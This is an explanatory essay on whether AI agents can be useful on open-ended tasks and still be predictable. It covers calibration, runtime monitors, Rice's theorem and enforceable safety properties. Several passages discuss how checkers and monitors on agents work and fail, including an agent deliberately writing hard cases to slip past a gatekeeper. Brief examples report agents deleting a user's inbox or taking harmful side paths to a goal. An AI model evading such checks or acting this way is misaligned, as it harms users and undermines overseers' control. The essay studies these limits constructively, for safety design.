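# Can AI agents be both open-ended and predictable?

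## What do "useful", "open-ended" and "unpredictable" mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, until the task ends or something stops it. Companies use agents to fix software, answer customers, search the web and book travel. Agents are appealing because nobody has to write out the steps beforehand. But people worry that an agent that picks its own steps may pick one nobody expected. Some people go further and claim that an agent cannot be useful on open-ended tasks without being unpredictable. We call this the inseparability claim. Whether it is true depends on what "predictable" means, and the word has at least four meanings.

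### The loop, the tools and the harness

Suppose someone asks an agent to book flights and a hotel for their parents' long weekend in Lisbon, for no more than 700 dollars. Similar products already exist. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes one that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, breaks the loop into planning, acting and observing. In the Lisbon example, the model might first write that it needs Friday flights, then send a flight-search tool a structured request with the cities and dates. Software around the model runs the search and returns the list of flights as new input. The next action could be a hotel search, or a second flight search because the Friday fares use up most of the budget. The software around the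 model is called the harness. It gives the model its tools, runs the actions, and can refuse an action or hold it until a person agrees. The full sequence of actions and results in one run is called a trajectory.

An agent's tools determine its action space, the set of actions it can take. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, distinguishes tools that read data (a flight search), tools that analyse it, and tools that change something in the outside world (a payment). Tools also differ in breadth. The Lisbon agent has a small action space if it has only a flight search, a hotel search and a booking form. If it can control a web browser, it can do most of what a person can do on a website, including things its developers never considered. Action spaces have been growing. Stein classified 177,436 public tools and estimated from downloads that tools that change something in the outside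 world rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mostly because of general-purpose tools such as browser control.

An agent is useful to the extent that it completes the tasks people give it. The usual measure is task success, the share of runs that end in a correct result. Whether a result is correct depends on the state of the world. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation, as the AI company Anthropic points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 800 trip requests and scored agents' plans by fixed rules. The agents had four search tools, a tool for submitting the plan, and at most 15 calls. A plan passed only if everything in it existed, the traveller could get from each stop to the next in time, the total fitted the budget, and the plan met needs that the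 request implied without stating, such as suitable facilities for elderly travellers. GPT-5.6, the strongest of the fifteen models tested, passed on 46.2% of the solvable requests, and the median model passed on 6.6%. GPT-5.6 rarely invented a hotel, but it missed implied needs on more than half of the tasks that had any.

In everyday use, a task is open-ended when nobody can list the steps beforehand and many different results would do. This is looser than the formal definitions in the research literature. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* recommends agents for these problems, where developers cannot predict how many steps the work will take or hardcode a path through it. For tasks with known steps, it recommends workflows, in which ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and the model carries them out. The Lisbon request is modestly open-ended because many combinations of flight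 and hotel would please the parents, and the right second search depends on what the first one returned.

### Four kinds of predictability

One way to measure run-to-run variation is to give the agent the Lisbon request a hundred times and calculate the share of runs that follow the most common trajectory. That share depends heavily on how finely one describes a trajectory. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran 19 office-type tasks ten times each on six models. On a scale where 1 means identical, similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the details passed to those tools (search terms, dates, message texts). The final written answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) explains that runs can still differ when the model's random sampling is turned off, because of slightly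 different tool results, rounding in the arithmetic and differences in hardware.

Action prediction means foreseeing exactly what the agent will do next. An observer assigns probabilities to the possible next actions and is scored on the probability it gave to the action the agent took, averaged over steps. Engineers try to predict tool calls because a correctly guessed call can run early, which saves waiting time. They usually report a cruder figure, how often the top guess was exactly right. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) reported up to 55%. In *Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small model guessed its own next call, including the details, on simulated airline customer-service tasks. It was right 35.6% of the time before training and 68.0% after. Even before training, it was right more often than the smaller models of the same family that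 the researchers tried as guessers.

These forecasts look one step ahead and use the whole history up to that point. Predicting a complete trajectory is much harder. If an observer is right 90% of the time at each step and errors are independent, they would get all of a 15-step trajectory right about one time in five. An agent can also be repeatable without being foreseeable, since software that takes the same path every time it gets the same request may still surprise everyone the first time it gets a new one.

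Outcome prediction means estimating whether an agent will reach its goal, rather than the steps it will take. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target as the probability that a run eventually succeeds, given its history so far. The focus is on the outcome because long tasks allow many valid paths, so it is often unclear whether a given step was correct. The predictions are judged by their calibration, meaning that about 80% of the runs given an 80% chance of success should succeed.

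A useful forecast needs discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, as well as calibration. A forecaster who gave GPT-5.6 a 46% chance on every solvable trip request in the test by Qi and colleagues would be almost perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide which plans to check. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found both calibration and discrimination lacking on 100 hard programming tasks. When Gemini 3 Pro reviewed finished solutions by an agent built on the same model, its forecasts averaged 77%, but the true success rate was 22%. It ranked successes above failures only slightly more often than chance would. These results cover particular models on difficult work, though, and calibration elsewhere has been improving.

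The last kind is the invariant, a property that every trajectory must have, such as "total payments never exceed 700 dollars". It is measured by the probability that the property holds in every run, a far stricter standard than a good average. If an agent overspends in 1% of runs, the chance of a hundred runs without overspending is about 37%. Testing can't guarantee an invariant, since even 300 clean runs are compatible with a true violation rate near 1%. A harness that refuses any payment that would take the total above the limit can guarantee it, provided every payment passes through that harness. The check also has to cover the whole trajectory, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends for agents in general, because an agent that spends 900 dollars and then obtains a refund can end within budget despite having broken the rule.

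The four measures can come apart completely. Here are two invented Lisbon agents, each with 100 runs of the same request.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on the most common trajectory | 96 | 4 |
| Average probability an observer gave to the action taken | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Average forecast of success, and actual success | 90%, 3% | 90%, 91% |
| Runs within 700 dollars | 98 | 100, because the harness refuses larger payments |

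Agent A always picks the cheapest flight and the cheapest hotel, which has no lift. Anyone who has watched it a few times can predict what it will do, but its own forecasts are worthless and nothing limits its spending. Agent B searches differently each time, and hardly anyone could guess its next move, but a customer would still find it easier to rely on than A.

Real agents show a milder form of the same split. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on general assistant tasks and airline customer service, scoring consistency, calibration and rule violations separately. Larger models generally had better calibration and fewer or milder violations, but they were often no more consistent than smaller models, and sometimes less. This may be because a more capable model has more ways to solve a task. A single "predictability" score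 would hide these differences. The researchers add that similar trajectories may not be desirable in open-ended creative work.

### Three versions of the claim

The strong version of the inseparability claim is that no kind of predictability is compatible with open-ended usefulness. One counterexample would refute it, such as an agent that does well on unscripted tasks while its forecasts stay calibrated or while a spending limit holds in every run.

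According to the middle version, each gain in predictability makes an agent somewhat less useful. A single counterexample is less damaging here, since a defender can weaken the claim to "nearly always", and the more interesting question is how much usefulness is lost. Much practical advice assumes a similar trade-off. Anthropic presents workflows as the choice for predictability and consistency, and agents as the choice for flexibility. But this guidance is about choosing between two designs, not about how much less useful a given limit would make a given agent. The result from Ji and colleagues seems to conflict with a universal trade-off, since correct guesses on the airline tasks nearly doubled while task success went from 21.6% to 23.1%, though I would not rely on it heavily.

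The model was small and failed most of the tasks, and the training rewarded better guessing, so the agent may have behaved much as before. Predictability depends partly on the observer, so a better observer can make an agent more predictable without making it less useful or open-ended.

In the weak version, only the agent's exact actions must be unpredictable. We could still make sound forecasts of whether it will succeed and set firm limits on what can happen along the way. For example, we couldn't predict which hotel the agent will look at third, but we could still expect the bill to stay under 700 dollars.

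### Constraints and what they cost

Developers can limit an agent in three main ways. One is to give it fewer actions, such as by leaving out the browser or the payment tool. A fixed procedure is the extreme case, with only one permitted action at each step. Outsiders can also restrict what an agent can do. Stoltz (2026) reports in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers. Having fewer options makes the agent's next action easier to predict and rules out some events.

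Plan approval requires a person or another overseer to accept a plan or action before the agent carries it out. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes a traveller who sets a budget, lets the agent coordinate flights and hotel, and approves both bookings at once. The approver learns what the agent is about to do, though perhaps only moments before, and approval does not limit how erratic the agent's search for that plan or action can be.

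Enforced invariants let the agent choose its own path and block only actions that would break a stated rule. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *The Rise of Agentic Commerce* (2025) gives an example for the same Google protocol, in which an agent looking for a flight and a hotel within 700 dollars books both together only when the conditions hold. This guarantees only the invariant, so the agent could still book a 650-dollar trip to the wrong city.

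Real systems mix these methods. In November 2026, the travel-technology company Travelport, the payment company Mastercard and two partners announced a live trial in which an agent searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a flight. According to FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026), the user first approved the specific booking and price, and the payment could go through only if the transaction matched that approval. The agent never had access to the card number. The trial shows that such a check can work in a live purchase, but it doesn't compare success rates with and without the check, so we can't know how the check affects the success rate.

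The loss from a constraint is the agent's task success rate without it minus its rate with it, for the same model and tasks. If the Lisbon agent succeeds on 70% of trips without a spending rule and 66% with one, the loss is four percentage points. The loss can be negative if the constraint prevents mistakes the agent would otherwise make.

Measuring reliably how much a constraint lowers an agent's score requires keeping the rest of the harness and the set of tasks the same, including any tasks the constraint makes impossible. One run per task is rarely enough. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks and found that an unchanged agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. A four-point drop between a single run without the constraint and a single run with it could therefore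 be pure noise.

The unconstrained agent should also have the same information and the same limit on calls as the constrained agent. Constraints often come with extra help, such as a written list of the rules or an error message that explains a refusal. If only the constrained agent gets that help, the comparison can't separate the effect of the help from the effect of the constraints. Overspending needs consistent treatment too. If the scorer counts every trip above 700 dollars as a failure, a spending rule may appear to raise success when it only enforces the scorer's own definition.

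Faulty tasks can distort test results. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a popular test, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. A subtler problem is that a test can penalize an agent for a good solution its designers did not expect. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a simulated booking task and reached a better solution for the customer, which the test marked as a failure. A constraint that closed the loophole would not have lowered the agent's score on that task, even though it would have left the customer worse off.

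## Why might usefulness require unpredictability?

Serious arguments for the inseparability claim come from computer chess, research on creative search, the mathematics of computer programs, and cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things). Few of the people who developed these arguments were thinking about AI agents doing everyday tasks such as booking a hotel, and the arguments cast doubt on different kinds of predictability.

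### Predicting a better player

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. None of its programmers could have beaten him. If one of them had been able to foresee Deep Blue's move in every position, that programmer could have beaten Kasparov too, by playing the same moves. Building a player better than themselves therefore meant building one whose moves they could not always foresee.

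*Vinge's Principle*, a page on the AI and mathematics website Arbital, states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about a mind much greater than his own. Simple domains such as noughts and crosses are an exception, because people already know the best play and no machine can surprise them by playing better.

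The same reasoning applies to any agent that makes better choices than its user. If the Lisbon agent finds a combination of flights and hotel that the customer would never have found, the customer couldn't have named it beforehand. People most want help with the choices they can't make well themselves, and these are also the choices they are least able to predict.

But you can be very sure of the result without being able to predict the moves. Suppose you watch Deep Blue play chess and, before each move, assign a probability to every legal move. Someone who knows nothing about chess might give each of the 20 legal first moves 5%. Now imagine a second player, RandomBlue, that picks each move at random using your probabilities. You would assign the same probabilities to both players' moves, but you would still bet on Deep Blue to beat a grandmaster and on RandomBlue to lose.

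A simpler game shows how this is possible. A player faces ten positions in a row, each with two available moves. One move keeps the game alive and the other loses it. You can't tell which is which, so you give each move a 50% chance of being played. Deep Blue can identify the good move, so you expect it to survive all ten positions. RandomBlue tosses a coin each time and survives about one game in a thousand. Your forecasts of the individual moves are identical, but only Deep Blue's choices depend on which move is good. So if Deep Blue plays a move you thought had a 2% chance, you suspect that it found something you missed, whereas you would suspect a blunder if RandomBlue played the same move.

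Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for this state, in which we become more sure of the final result as we become less sure of the next move. Vinge's Principle therefore supports the weak version of the inseparability claim, which is about exact actions, but not the strong one. The principle is less reassuring about today's agents than about Deep Blue, because Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal and had good evidence that it could achieve it. The best model in the trip-planning test by Qi and colleagues failed more than half of the solvable requests, so a customer who can't predict its steps can't be confident about the result either.

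### A proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the chess argument into a proof about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. It goes like this:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
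4. By definition, no person is as smart as a superintelligence.
5. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

This argument works only if "accurately" means "every time". A person who correctly predicted nine decisions out of ten could still be less intelligent than the system, because the system's advantage might lie entirely in the tenth. Yampolskiy accepts this and limits the result to predicting specific actions "precisely and consistently". He grants that better-than-random statistical forecasts remain possible, and that we can often predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps in between.

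Nor does the proof touch invariants. Nobody could foresee Deep Blue's moves, but everybody could be sure that it wouldn't move a rook diagonally.

There is also a gap between the second and third steps. Someone who has never played chess could predict Deep Blue's move by running an identical copy on the same position. They would be making the same decisions as Deep Blue without becoming any better at chess. A reader commenting on Arbital's page raises a slower version of this objection, in which a person works through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. The page allows for such cases, since it says only that we lose the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". Yampolskiy's proof has no such condition. For language-model agents, a copy is an imperfect predictor because prices change and small differences in hardware can alter a run, but neither obstacle depends on how intelligent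 the agent is.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. This would follow only if safety required predicting every action, and his proof doesn't show that it does. His remark that most paths to a desirable result are undesirable is more persuasive. An agent might get the parents to Lisbon within budget, as predicted, by cancelling another trip they had booked. Someone who can't predict the path therefore needs limits on it as well as a forecast of the result.

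### Novelty as part of the definition

Another argument starts from what "open-ended" means. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter definition than the everyday one. It applies to systems that keep producing new artifacts, such as scientific papers, aircraft designs or strategies for the game of Go. A system is open-ended, for a given observer, if its artifacts are both novel and learnable.

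Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error when they predict artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that an observer who stops learning will always find some later artifact harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the history makes any future artifact easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student reading another laboratory's papers. Someone who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper they read helps them predict the next.

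A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails the learnability condition, because the observer can't use past channels to predict the next one. So the definition excludes pure randomness. The definition also depends on the observer. The Go program AlphaGo was open-ended for human experts during its training, since it kept finding strategies that surprised them and that they could learn from. An oracle that already knew perfect play would not have found any of those strategies new.

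Under this definition, an open-ended system must be somewhat unpredictable. Hughes and colleagues describe such systems as "increasingly unpredictable by design". But the definition still allows a good deal of prediction. Suppose an observer's error equals the number of artifacts they are looking ahead, so that ℓ(t, T) = T − t, which satisfies both conditions. After ten artifacts, the observer's error is 1 for the eleventh and 10 for the twentieth. After nineteen artifacts, the error for the twentieth has fallen to 1. An observer who keeps learning can therefore always predict the next artifact equally well, even though the distant future stays hard to predict.

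The error measure also depends on what the observer cares about. If it counts only whether a trip went over budget, a system that always stays within budget will never be novel, however inventive its itineraries are. The same system could be novel by a measure that compares hotels and routes. Hughes and colleagues add that today's language models, trained on a fixed body of data, aren't open-ended for an observer who can model that data. The definition therefore covers a narrower and more ambitious class of systems than most of today's agents.

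Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) draw a stronger conclusion from the same definition in *Position*, which argues that safety research must come before the deployment of open-ended agents. They assume that a larger prediction error means the observer gave the artifact a lower probability. The novelty condition then implies that there will always be future artifacts to which today's observer gives a lower probability. They conclude that open-ended systems are intrinsically unpredictable, which limits our ability to anticipate harm.

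The first half of this conclusion is right, but the second half, about harm, needs another premise. Suppose a travel system chooses at first among 100 equally likely itineraries and later among a million. The chance of guessing its choice falls from 1% to 0.0001%, but if the harness refuses every itinerary above 700 dollars, the chance of overspending is zero in both cases.

The paper's formulas define novelty and harm separately. Sheth and colleagues define risk as the expected value of a harm function, which doesn't appear in the novelty condition. They also describe an alignment failure in which people judge one artifact acceptable but a later one is unacceptable. They concede that this condition is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because it needs some account of human values. Their example of an agent that deleted a user's inbox illustrates an agent losing its instructions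 more than it illustrates novelty.

Sheth and colleagues' worry is stronger where nobody knows how to measure the harm. A rule about spending is easy to write because money is easy to count. But they also imagine a system that produces a sequence of scientific discoveries, one of which might help someone make a dangerous biological agent. The people running the system may not recognise the danger until it has made the discovery, and by then it may be too late for a rule. This is a good reason to expect some invariants to be hard to state, but it doesn't show how many of the useful ones are.

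Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. They illustrate this with OpenClaw, an agent platform that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-on skills. OpenClaw's security may well have failed to keep up with its growth. But one hurried launch can't show that every safety measure makes a system slower or less inventive, and their own proposals include constraints meant to preserve exploration.

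### What no program can work out about all programs

Some limits on prediction can be proved mathematically. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide, from the code alone, whether each one may run. One program searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists, but nobody has proved or disproved it, so nobody currently knows whether this short program is safe. A test that runs it for a million steps would find no problem, but the program could still open the safe later.

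A gatekeeper that always gave the right answer could also decide whether any program ever stops. Someone could add a final instruction to the program that opens the safe, then ask the gatekeeper whether the safe stays shut. It would stay shut only if the program never stopped. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program, so no such gatekeeper can exist.

Rice's theorem generalises the point to any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. Formally, let C be a set of programs such that any two programs computing the same function are either both in C or both outside it. An algorithm can decide membership of C only if C contains every program or none. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself. *The Unverifiability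 of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of having at most 100 internal states, which anyone can check by counting.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply this to agents with tools. A language model on its own does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, but one that can write programs, run them and read the results is, in principle, a general-purpose computer. The paper describes an agent that runs a harmless tool and requests a dangerous program only if the tool finishes. Predicting whether the agent will ever make that request means predicting whether the tool will finish, and for some tools no algorithm can do that for every input. A list of approved tools doesn't solve the problem if it includes a code interpreter, because the agent can give the interpreter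 the dangerous program as data.

This gives defenders of the inseparability claim a serious argument. The agents that can do the most varied work tend to have general tools such as interpreters and browsers, and the theorem applies to agents with such tools. Real computers are finite, but that helps only partly. Franco and Gershenson show that safety becomes decidable when there are limits on an agent's memory, running time and the size of its values, provided that an algorithm can recognise the dangerous programs. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

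However, Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, which engineers often do. The theorem also has nothing to do with usefulness. The Goldbach program is very hard to predict and would help no one, while people rely every day on web browsers, which run a language the theorem applies to.

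A checker can also refuse any program it can't prove safe. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can work this way if it has a checkable list containing everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. Linux already does this for small programs that run inside the core of the operating system. The drawback is that some harmless programs are rejected too. To measure how many, Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a simple type and admitted only those with no forbidden instruction anywhere. This crude rule admitted no unsafe machines, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Exact checking is possible for machines this small, so a better rule could have accepted all the safe ones. Most of a cautious gatekeeper's unnecessary rejections may therefore come from crude rules rather than from the theorem.

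Hard cases also seem to be rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest, with 24 instructions, watching a program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Watching for 128 steps missed none among programs of any length. Pérez-Acle calls the difficulty "adversarial, not typical". Agents don't write random programs, so we can infer little about real agents from these rates, and an agent trying to get past the checker could write the hard cases deliberately. Even then, a harness can block the forbidden operation when the program attempts it, without having predicted it.

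### No shortcut to the answer

A related argument is that some systems take almost as much computation to predict as to run. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram studied cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next colour from its neighbourhood. Some rules produce repeating patterns, so a simple formula gives the result after any number of steps. Wolfram compares two of these with a third rule whose pattern seems to have no such formula, so that the only way to find the result is to trace every step. He calls such systems computationally irreducible.

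Wolfram gives a reason to expect powerful systems to be unpredictable. A universal system can imitate any other system, including one built to predict it, so a predictor that could outrun every universal system would have to outrun itself, which is impossible. Pérez-Acle proves a similar result for gatekeepers that check whether a program will misbehave within a fixed number of steps. Running the program for that many steps always gives the answer, but any gatekeeper that is never wrong must take nearly that long on some programs.

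Irreducibility is a weaker obstacle than undecidability, since an observer can get the answer by running the system. It could still matter a great deal for an agent that works for days, because a forecast that takes days to produce isn't much use. But an observer may not need every detail. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible systems are predictable at a coarser scale, where a simpler system reproduces their large-scale behaviour. Similarly, someone could forecast the cost of a trip without working out which hotels the agent will look at. Whether an irreducible system allows a coarse forecast depends on the system and the question.

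### Enough responses for every disturbance

Ashby's law of requisite variety may be the best argument for giving agents a wide choice of actions. Ashby introduced it with a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A disturbance determines a row of a table, and a regulator sees the row and chooses a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet, and the regulator's goal is to get an *a*.

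| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

With all three responses available, the regulator can always get an *a* by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, it can't get an *a* when disturbance 3 comes up. With only one response left, the three disturbances lead to three different outcomes, and the regulator has no control over which one occurs.

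The general result holds when no single response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances. Each response can then turn at most one disturbance into the desired outcome. If nine things can go wrong with the Lisbon trip, each needing its own remedy, and the agent has three remedies, it can rescue the planned weekend in at most three of the nine cases. Across all nine, there are at least 9 ÷ 3 = 3 different outcomes. To rescue the weekend every time, the agent needs nine remedies. Ashby also writes the law with logarithms, where V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities and V(outcomes) is at least V(disturbances) − V(responses).

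Open-ended tasks bring many disturbances, including some that nobody anticipated. An agent needs many possible responses to cope with them, which makes its next response harder for an observer to guess. Removing some of those responses would make the agent easier to predict but worse at its job. This tradeoff is the middle version of the inseparability claim.

But this variety is meant to make the outcome more predictable. Ashby compares two heated water baths. In the better one, the heater may switch on and off in a complicated pattern, but the temperature stays so steady that nobody reading the thermometer could tell whether cold water or a draught had disturbed the bath. An agent with nine remedies is likewise harder to follow step by step than one with three, but the parents are more likely to get their weekend.

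Variety in this sense is also different from randomness. For a continuing stream of events, Ashby derives the bound

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R).

Here H measures uncertainty, D is the disturbance, R is the response and E is the outcome. H_D(R) is the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who knows the disturbance. The bound is lowest when this term is zero, which means that the disturbance completely determines the response. Ashby's ideal regulator therefore has a large repertoire and no random variation. Anyone who knew its rule and saw the same cancellation notice could predict what it would do. Ashby's law gives no reason to think that real agents benefit from any tendency to respond differently to the same situation.

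Control can sometimes take fewer responses than there are disturbances, because buffering absorbs some disturbances passively. For this reason, Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* rejects a stronger form of the law that people often quote, in which control always takes at least as many responses as disturbances. A tortoise's shell protects it from many kinds of blow without the tortoise doing anything. The page also mentions a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment. A refundable ticket could buffer the Lisbon agent by making several problems harmless at once. With enough buffering, an agent might give up many of its actions and lose little, so we can't tell from the law how much a smaller action space would hurt an agent in practice.

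### Creativity and control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, consider automated searches that keep inventing things, much as biological evolution does. They ask whether anyone can control the results without stopping the inventions. To illustrate the problem, they compare two imagined societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, basic researchers study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and restricts what they can tell each other. The second society will probably make much less progress, but the first may discover and publish better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons.

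The designer of an open-ended search has less direct control than someone who trains a system towards a stated target. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives and waits to see how people respond. Evolution, for example, selected for survival and reproduction, but eventually produced humans, who invented birth control. Small changes early in such a process can have large effects later, so the designer may have no idea whether a new incentive will make the results safer.

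The two societies differ in several ways, though, so it is hard to tell which difference accounts for the discoveries the second one loses. Its agency chooses the topics, limits communication and presumably keeps dangerous discoveries from spreading. A third society could let its scientists choose their own topics and share nearly everything, but prohibit work on a short list of weapons. It would lose some discoveries, perhaps including valuable ones, but there is no obvious reason it would lose as many as the centrally planned society. Ecoffet and colleagues mention real arrangements closer to this, such as the responsible disclosure of software flaws in computer security. But a short list covers only the dangers people already know about.

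Ecoffet and colleagues offer mixed historical evidence. People bred wolves into friendly dogs, and an experiment with foxes produced tame animals within 30 generations, so the products of an open-ended process can respond well to later shaping. But when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads damaged the ecosystem and didn't solve the problem. Ecoffet and colleagues think that open-ended searches may have large-scale regularities that designers could learn to exploit, but they don't claim to have found them.

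They do suggest two experiments. Researchers could run a search for a while, split it into several copies with different random choices, and measure how far the copies drift apart. To test control, they could run a search for as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Comparing the number of discoveries with and without that rule would show how much the rule reduces novelty, which the story of the two societies can't show.

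## Can behaviour be new and still stay within known bounds?

If a search kept finding new robot behaviours without ever trying one that crashes, nobody could say what the next behaviour would be, except that it wouldn't be a crash. Deep Blue was similar, since the first two moves by each side in chess can unfold in 197,281 ways, all of them legal. We use "bounded novelty" to mean behaviour that is new in its details but certain to satisfy stated invariants.

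Strict rules can still permit an enormous number of trajectories. An agent that takes 15 steps and has 20 possible actions at each one can follow about 33 billion billion trajectories. If a rule forbids half of the actions at every step, a million billion remain.

### Watching instead of predicting

A harness can keep an agent within a refund limit without any prediction of what the agent will ask for next, or whether it will ever stop asking. The harness keeps a running total of refunds, adds each new amount before paying it, and refuses if the result is over the limit. This takes one addition and one comparison. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of a property that no algorithm can check correctly for every program, but that applies to a checker that has to decide in advance.

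Pérez-Acle describes a program that submits its own code to the gatekeeper, opens the safe if the gatekeeper approves, and otherwise does nothing. Any gatekeeper that rules on the code beforehand will be wrong about this program. A guard standing next to the safe avoids this problem because he can stop someone from opening it without judging their plans. Pérez-Acle proves that watching a program as it runs catches every violation of a rule of the form "never do X".

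*Intent-Driven Computing* objects that monitors see effects only after the damage may already be done. This is a fair criticism of a monitor that reads logs, but not of a harness that checks each payment before releasing it.

The harness must be able to recognise the forbidden step. Franco and Gershenson prove that no guardrail can block every program that computes the same thing as a given dangerous program while letting all others through. There are infinitely many ways to rewrite the program, and by Rice's theorem no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent. So "never open a network connection" is a much better rule for a harness than "never run anything that behaves like this virus", because connections are opened at a known place, whichever program opens them.

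*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests avoiding the problem at the design stage by building provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of this kind of monitoring. The monitor sees each step a program is about to take, remembers the earlier steps, and ends the run if the next one would break the rule. It has no information about the program's future or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

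1. The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Roughly, they have the form "X never happens". Rules of the form "Y eventually happens" don't qualify, because Y could still happen later, no matter how long a run has lasted.

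Schneider's simplest example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks every message in the second state. Here is how this rule and some others would work for the Lisbon agent.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Payments never total more than 700 dollars | Yes | It can add up the payments |
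| No messages after opening the passport file | Yes | It only has to remember that the file was opened |
| A confirmed booking eventually follows every payment | No | The confirmation might always still come |
| Nobody can work out the passport number from the agent's messages | No | It depends on what the agent would have sent if the number had been different |
| The customer never waits more than 60 seconds for a reply | No | The monitor can stop the agent but not the clock |

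The last rule is a safety property, which shows that the three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because the monitor must also be able to prevent the violation. Schneider notes that such a rule becomes enforceable if it counts the program's steps instead of seconds, since the monitor can end the run before the limit. Ending the run would avoid breaking the rule, but the customer still wouldn't get a reply.

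Because of the second condition, the Lisbon limit has to apply to spending at every moment and not just to the final bill, since a later refund could still bring the final bill under the limit. This stricter rule also blocks some acceptable trips, such as one where the agent books a better hotel before cancelling the first. Schneider points out that a stricter rule always enforces the original one but may exclude acceptable runs. In the extreme case it permits no runs at all, which enforces the original rule perfectly but makes the agent useless.

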